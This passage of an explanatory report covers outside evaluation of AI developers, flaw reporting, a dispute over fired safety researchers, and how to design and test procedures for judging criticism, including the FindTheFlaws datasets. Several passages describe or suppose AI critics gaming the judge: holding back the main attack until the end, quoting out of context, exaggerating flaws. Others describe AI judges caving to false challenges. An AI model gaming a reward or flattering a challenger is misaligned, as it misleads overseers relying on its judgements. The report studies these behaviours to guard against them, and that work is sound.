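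OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles the company issued in September included time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a weakness before it is repaired would help attackers. Without a fixed end to the delay, however, the company would have no deadline and could put off the repair.

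Transluce's terms come closest to putting the evidence before somebody who can act on it. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to OpenAI, that committee can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, but the terms don't oblige anyone to answer the findings.

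### Reports from people with no contract

Most people who find a flaw in an AI system have no agreement with its developer. They may not know where to report it, and testing the system may break the developer's terms of use. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) propose three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not just security holes, and promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to every organisation the flaw might affect.

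The last proposal matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer how to get round its safeguards may leave the others exposed. The form would also help developers reproduce the problem, which they can't do from a vague warning.

These remedies would get more usable reports to the right people, but developers would still decide which ones to uphold. Developers would also face curl's problem if AI made it easy to fill in the form with plausible nonsense. Requiring steps that reproduce the flaw would help, since the developer could try them before reading the rest.

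### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

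The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job.

Both sides could be partly right, because someone can raise a valid concern and break a confidentiality rule while doing so. OpenAI's written policy separates raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Employees have been able to use an anonymous line since April 2024, and the policy also recognises their right to report to government agencies. That right wouldn't cover a conversation with METR's staff, because METR is not a government agency. Whether these conversations went beyond what the researchers' jobs allowed depends on what the researchers disclosed and what their managers had approved, and the public statements don't settle that.

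In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. But their fear is reasonable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues know that three people lost their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator. If those colleagues don't know exactly what wasn't allowed, saying less is safest.

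A fall in the number of concerns employees raise could mean that they are afraid or that there are fewer problems. A shift from signed to anonymous reports would be better evidence of fear. OpenAI could also publish examples of what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first, which would reduce the uncertainty whichever side is right about the dismissals. For now, an employee who isn't on the approved list can't discuss a doubt about a model with Apollo without OpenAI knowing.

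## How can a procedure for judging criticism be designed and tested?

OpenAI's testers warned that a model felt off, which gave the company nothing specific to check. A fixed procedure can ask more of the critic, and also of the people who respond. One version has four steps:

1. For each flaw, the critic states the claim, its location in the work, evidence the judge can check, the consequence if the claim is true, and what would refute it.
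2. The defender answers each point separately, either conceding it or giving evidence against it.
3. The critic may reply once to each answer but may not raise new points.
4. The judge upholds or rejects each point and gives a reason.

For the supplier report, one point might go like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The report overstates the supplier's revenue growth last year |
| Location | Second sentence of the summary |
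| Evidence | Page 12 of the accounts shows revenue rising from £50 million to £57 million, which is 14%, not 41% |
| Consequence | The supplier falls short of the manager's minimum of 20% growth |
| What would refute it | Restated accounts with a higher figure |
| Defender's answer | Page 31 gives growth of 41% for the online division |
| Critic's reply | The sentence in the report is about the whole company |
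| Ruling | Upheld, because page 31 supports 41% for one division only |

Without the critic's reply, the manager might have kept the 41% because page 31 really does contain it.

Researchers don't appear to have tested these four steps together. The evidence for each step comes from studies of similar processes, mostly peer review at AI conferences.

### What the critic has to supply

Even expert critics make claims that the work itself refutes. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check reviewers' criticisms of 101 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a large AI conference. Of the 5,527 criticisms that could in principle be checked against the paper, the model judged 18.2% to be clearly refuted by it. One reviewer, for instance, was surprised that a paper didn't mention an earlier study, but the published paper discusses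 that study by name.

The AI model could call a criticism refuted only if it quoted at least eight consecutive words from the paper and a program confirmed the quotation. This rule probably missed some false criticisms. But the model read the final versions of the papers, and authors may have added missing material after reviewers complained, which would make some valid criticisms look false. About 89% of the refuted criticisms alleged that something was missing. The true rate of false criticisms could therefore be higher or lower than 18.2%.

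A procedure can apply the same rule to critics and require them to quote their evidence. An automatic check stops them from inventing quotations, and the judge can read the quotations before the critic's verdict, which seemed to help DeepMind's raters. The judge still has to decide whether a genuine quotation supports the claim. A critic who says that something is missing can't quote it, but can list the sections they searched and the terms they searched for. Agreement between critics is a poor substitute for this evidence. When checked against the papers, criticisms that a second, independent committee had also made proved wrong about as often as the rest.

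There is much less evidence for asking critics to state the consequence of a flaw. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose that someone other than the reviewer check whether each important criticism is supported by evidence, interprets the paper correctly and is serious enough to justify its effect on the decision. The last check is hard to make unless the critic has stated the flaw's consequence. They tried their system on a single borderline paper, which shows that people can carry out such checks but not that the checks improve decisions.

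The argument for asking what would refute a criticism is based on reasoning alone. The answer tells the defender what to look for, and the question exposes complaints that no evidence could answer, such as "lacks rigour".

Giving critics a fixed list of questions seems to make them more thorough. *Structured peer review* describes a pilot at 23 journals in which reviewers answered nine questions, and fewer than 10% of reviewers skipped one. The reports they wrote in the usual way covered a median of only four of the nine. The first two reviewers of a paper made the same recommendation 41% of the time, compared with 30% under the journals' normal system. But the pilot was not randomised, and nobody checked whether the comments were correct.

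A small experiment by Liu, Guo and colleagues came closer to measuring accuracy. Twenty people ranked sets of three NeurIPS papers, with or without a checklist that an AI model had already filled in. Their rankings disagreed with those of the conference's reviewers on 48% of pairs without the checklist and 22% with it. Because participants saw the model's answers as well as the questions, the result doesn't show that a blank checklist would help.

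The form also needs space for concerns that don't fit it. The editors interviewed for *Journal editors’ perspectives on the communication practices in biomedical journals* valued free text more than boxes. A tester who feels uneasy about a model but can't name a flaw could use this space to request a particular test. The judge would then decide whether to run the test, not whether the unease was justified.

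### What the defender's answer can change

At ICLR, authors can answer their reviews before the final decision. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores before and after these answers in a collection of over 74,000 reviews. In 2024, reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged, raised 17% and lowered about 1%. In 2025, they left 75% unchanged, raised 23% and lowered about 1%. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that reviewers raised 18% of scores in 2022.

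Reviewers' scores rose more often after authors' answers that contained evidence, and tended to stay the same after vague ones. This fits the rule that a defender must concede or give evidence, but the support is weak. An AI model classified the answers, the estimates were imprecise, and answers that merely stated agreement or disagreement were also associated with higher scores. Authors can give evidence more easily when the reviewer was wrong, so something other than the evidence may have changed the reviewer's mind.

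A reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores predicted changes in that reviewer's score better than the authors' tactics did. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) likewise found, at a conference on language processing, that the gap between a reviewer's score and the others' mattered most. Convincing, specific and polite answers had small effects. This is another reason to collect each judge's ruling before the judges see one another's.

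Reviewers might leave so many scores alone because they are anchored to their first impression. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 108 researchers and a fake paper. Half saw an animated chart that had frozen on a very weak result. After they had scored the paper, the experimenters blamed a technical fault, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores. Their average rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, close to the 6.04 given by people who had seen the working chart from the start. The remaining difference was not significant, although the trial was too small to rule out modest anchoring. Participants could also change their minds unusually easily, because the software was at fault and they didn't have to admit to misjudging the paper.

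The same experiment supports ruling on each point separately. Of the 54 people who saw the frozen chart, 25 later changed their score for some aspect of the paper, but 11 of them left their overall score unchanged. Someone who looked only at overall scores would have missed those 11 people's changes.

Defenders may also promise to fix a flaw later. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit in which authors at ICLR 2025 made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper in their answers to reviewers and failed to keep about a quarter of them. A defender who promises a correction has conceded the point, so the judge should uphold the criticism and check afterwards that the defender made the change.

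### One reply, then a ruling on every point

The critic's reply is meant to expose answers that sound relevant but aren't, like many of the replies to COMPare. Limiting the critic to one reply is a compromise. The AI system in *DIAGPaper* (2026) contests each criticism separately for up to three rounds, and the debate experiments didn't establish how many turns work best. The ban on new points matters more than the number of replies, because without it a critic could save its main attack for the end, as one AI critic learned to do in training. A word limit would also help, because length alone can sway a judge.

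At conferences, the reviewer who made a criticism usually also decides whether the authors have answered it. Many points never get an explicit ruling from anyone else. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that the notes in which senior reviewers explained their decisions contained an average of four claims, although the reviewers had raised 18 issues. The judge in the four-step procedure has to rule on all 18. This takes longer, so an organisation may want to limit how many points a critic can submit.

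Judges can give reasons more easily if they use fixed labels for the defender's answers. In Rebuttal Bench, a test described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI system labels each criticism as resolved, partly resolved, not resolved or deflected by the authors. In some cases, the authors ran a weaker experiment than the reviewer had requested. The instructions also forbid the system from treating a reviewer's later satisfaction as proof that the authors resolved the problem. Human judges could adopt that rule too, since a critic may give up because they are tired of arguing.

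AI judges need an additional check for consistency. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) reports that an AI judge's preferences between two texts changed with their order and from one run to the next. An organisation can run each case in both orders and send it to a person if the rulings differ.

### Two rates for comparing procedures

Testing a procedure requires criticisms that researchers already know to be valid or false. They can then measure two rates:

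valid criticisms upheld = valid criticisms the judge upholds / all valid criticisms

false criticisms upheld = false criticisms the judge upholds / all false criticisms

The first rate should be high and the second low. The gap between them measures how well judges separate the two kinds. A judge who upholds everything scores 100% on both, so the gap is zero.

Suppose procedure A upholds 70% of valid criticisms and 30% of false ones, while procedure B upholds 85% and 55%. An organisation that only wanted to accept more valid criticism would choose B. But B is worse at separating valid from false criticism, since its two rates differ by 30 percentage points and A's differ by 40. Now suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and a critic attacks every output, naming the real flaw wherever there is one.

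| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid criticisms upheld (of 100) | 70 | 85 |
| False criticisms upheld (of 900) | 270 | 495 |
| Share of upheld criticisms that are valid | 20.6% | 14.7% |
| Correct rulings (of 1,000) | 700 | 490 |

B catches 15 more flaws than A and causes 225 more needless changes, so B is better only if missing a flaw does more than 15 times as much harm as a needless change. If missing a flaw does less than about four times as much harm, the organisation would do better to ignore this critic, because even with A, the harm from 270 needless changes would outweigh the benefit of catching 70 flaws. Counting correct rulings would be misleading here, because rejecting every criticism would give 900 correct rulings and leave all 100 flaws in place.

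B may do worse partly because its judges are more lenient. Suppose that judges' confidence in valid and false criticisms follows two bell curves of equal width. If the judges using A relaxed their standard until they upheld 85% of valid criticisms, they would uphold about 50% of false ones, so B's 55% is only slightly worse. Researchers can check for leniency by asking judges how likely each criticism is to be valid, then comparing the share of false criticisms each procedure upholds when both uphold the same share of valid ones.

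AI judges have shown a similar pattern. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) challenged eight AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions with different answers from another model. When the first answer was wrong, the challenge gave the right one. The table shows the average results for four ways of presenting the challenge.

| What the model saw | Valid challenges upheld | False challenges upheld | Gap in points |
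|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side, with reasoning | 56% | 31% | 25 |
| A follow-up message with the other model's full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 21 |
| A follow-up message with only the other answer, formally worded | 32% | 16% | 15 |
| A blunt follow-up such as "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | 17 |

Models accepted valid challenges most often when given the blunt message, but the gap between how often they accepted valid and false challenges was smaller than with the side-by-side display. Adding reasoning to the formal message widened the gap, but it also made models accept far more false challenges. An AI judge should therefore see the work, the criticism and the answer together in a new session, rather than receive the criticism as objections in a continuing conversation. These models are now old, so newer ones should be tested too.

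Researchers would need about 620 valid and 620 false criticisms for each procedure to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A's 40-point gap and B's 30-point gap at the usual 5% significance threshold. They would need more if each judge ruled on several criticisms, because rulings by the same judge tend to be similar.

### Building a test from known flaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this kind of test. Each contains long solutions or arguments, with expert judgements about whether they are sound and what is wrong with the flawed ones.

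| Collection | Subject | Content | Samples experts considered reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | AI solutions, including mistakes the models made unprompted | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Sound solutions and flawed ones written by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Sound and flawed solutions written by AI | 190 |
| Python650 | Programming | AI arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,266 |
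| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | AI solutions with a judgement on each sentence | 372 |

Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI models could detect flawed solutions and identify the errors in them. These turned out to be different abilities. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse at identifying the error. A test of judges should likewise count a ruling as correct only if the judge upheld the real flaw for the right reason.

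Python650 contains particularly hard cases, in which an argument has the right conclusion about whether a program works but the wrong explanation. The best model found the mistake in 40% of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26%. When the conclusion was also wrong, the model found the mistake in 77% of arguments and the experts in 60%. A judge who knows that a program is broken may therefore uphold a criticism that blames the wrong line, and the programmer will then change correct code.

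Researchers can turn this material into a test by pairing some flawed outputs with criticisms that name the known flaw, and others with criticisms that name something else. They also need false criticisms of sound outputs. The false criticisms should match the valid ones in length and style, or judges could sort them by tone. Liu, Guo and colleagues did this when they tested their AI checker. They took 25 sentences from a paper and turned each into a complaint that the paper omitted it. The complaint was false for that paper but valid for an unrelated one, so the checker had to consult the paper to tell the two cases apart. It was right in 48 of 50 cases. However, the method works only for omissions, and the valid cases are easy because the paper is unrelated.

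An organisation can also plant errors in its own work. It would take reports that experts have checked, change one figure, reference or step in a copy of each, and keep the original as the sound version. It would then assign judges to procedures at random and make sure nobody saw both versions of a report. If a critic names a flaw that nobody planted, experts should examine it before counting it as false, because they may have missed a real error in the "sound" report.

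Expert labels can be unreliable too. A single clinician identified the recorded error in 34% of the flawed medical solutions, compared with 80% for the best AI model. Several experts should therefore label each case, and researchers should drop cases where the experts can't agree.

### Where the test could mislead

Planted errors may be easier to judge than natural ones. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial, and their flawed solutions mostly contain errors serious enough to make the final answer wrong. Many real flaws are less serious, like the missing secondary outcomes that COMPare reported. Researchers can add real errors that experts have since confirmed, and report the two rates separately for planted and natural flaws. If procedure A beats procedure B only on planted flaws, that is a weak reason to adopt A.

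People also judge differently when they know they are being tested. They may check more carefully than usual, or uphold more criticisms because they expect to find flaws. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues therefore hid the purpose of their experiment. But their participants had no other reviewers watching them and no authors to face, so the experiment left out social pressures that could make a real reviewer defend their first opinion.

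An organisation could instead mix known cases into its judges' ordinary work, after telling them that it occasionally does this, and remove the cases before anyone relies on them. Flaws should be about as common in these cases as in the rest of the work, to keep the judges' expectations realistic. If 10% of outputs are flawed, collecting 620 valid criticisms would take 6,200 cases. Most organisations would therefore have to compare procedures in a separate experiment first, then check the result with fewer hidden cases.

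Critics will also adapt if a developer trains them against the procedure. An AI critic rewarded for each criticism the judge upholds could learn to quote genuine passages out of context, cite pages that judges rarely open or exaggerate the consequences of a flaw. It would still complete every field on the form and pass the quotation check. Suppose judges using A still uphold 70% of valid criticisms after this training but now uphold 45% of false ones. The gap between these rates has fallen from 40 points to 25, below the 30 that B had before any training.

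A fixed set of criticisms can't reveal this problem. Researchers need to train the critic against each procedure, have it criticize new outputs, and measure both rates again. The outputs have to be new because FindTheFlaws is public, and a critic may have been trained on its answers.
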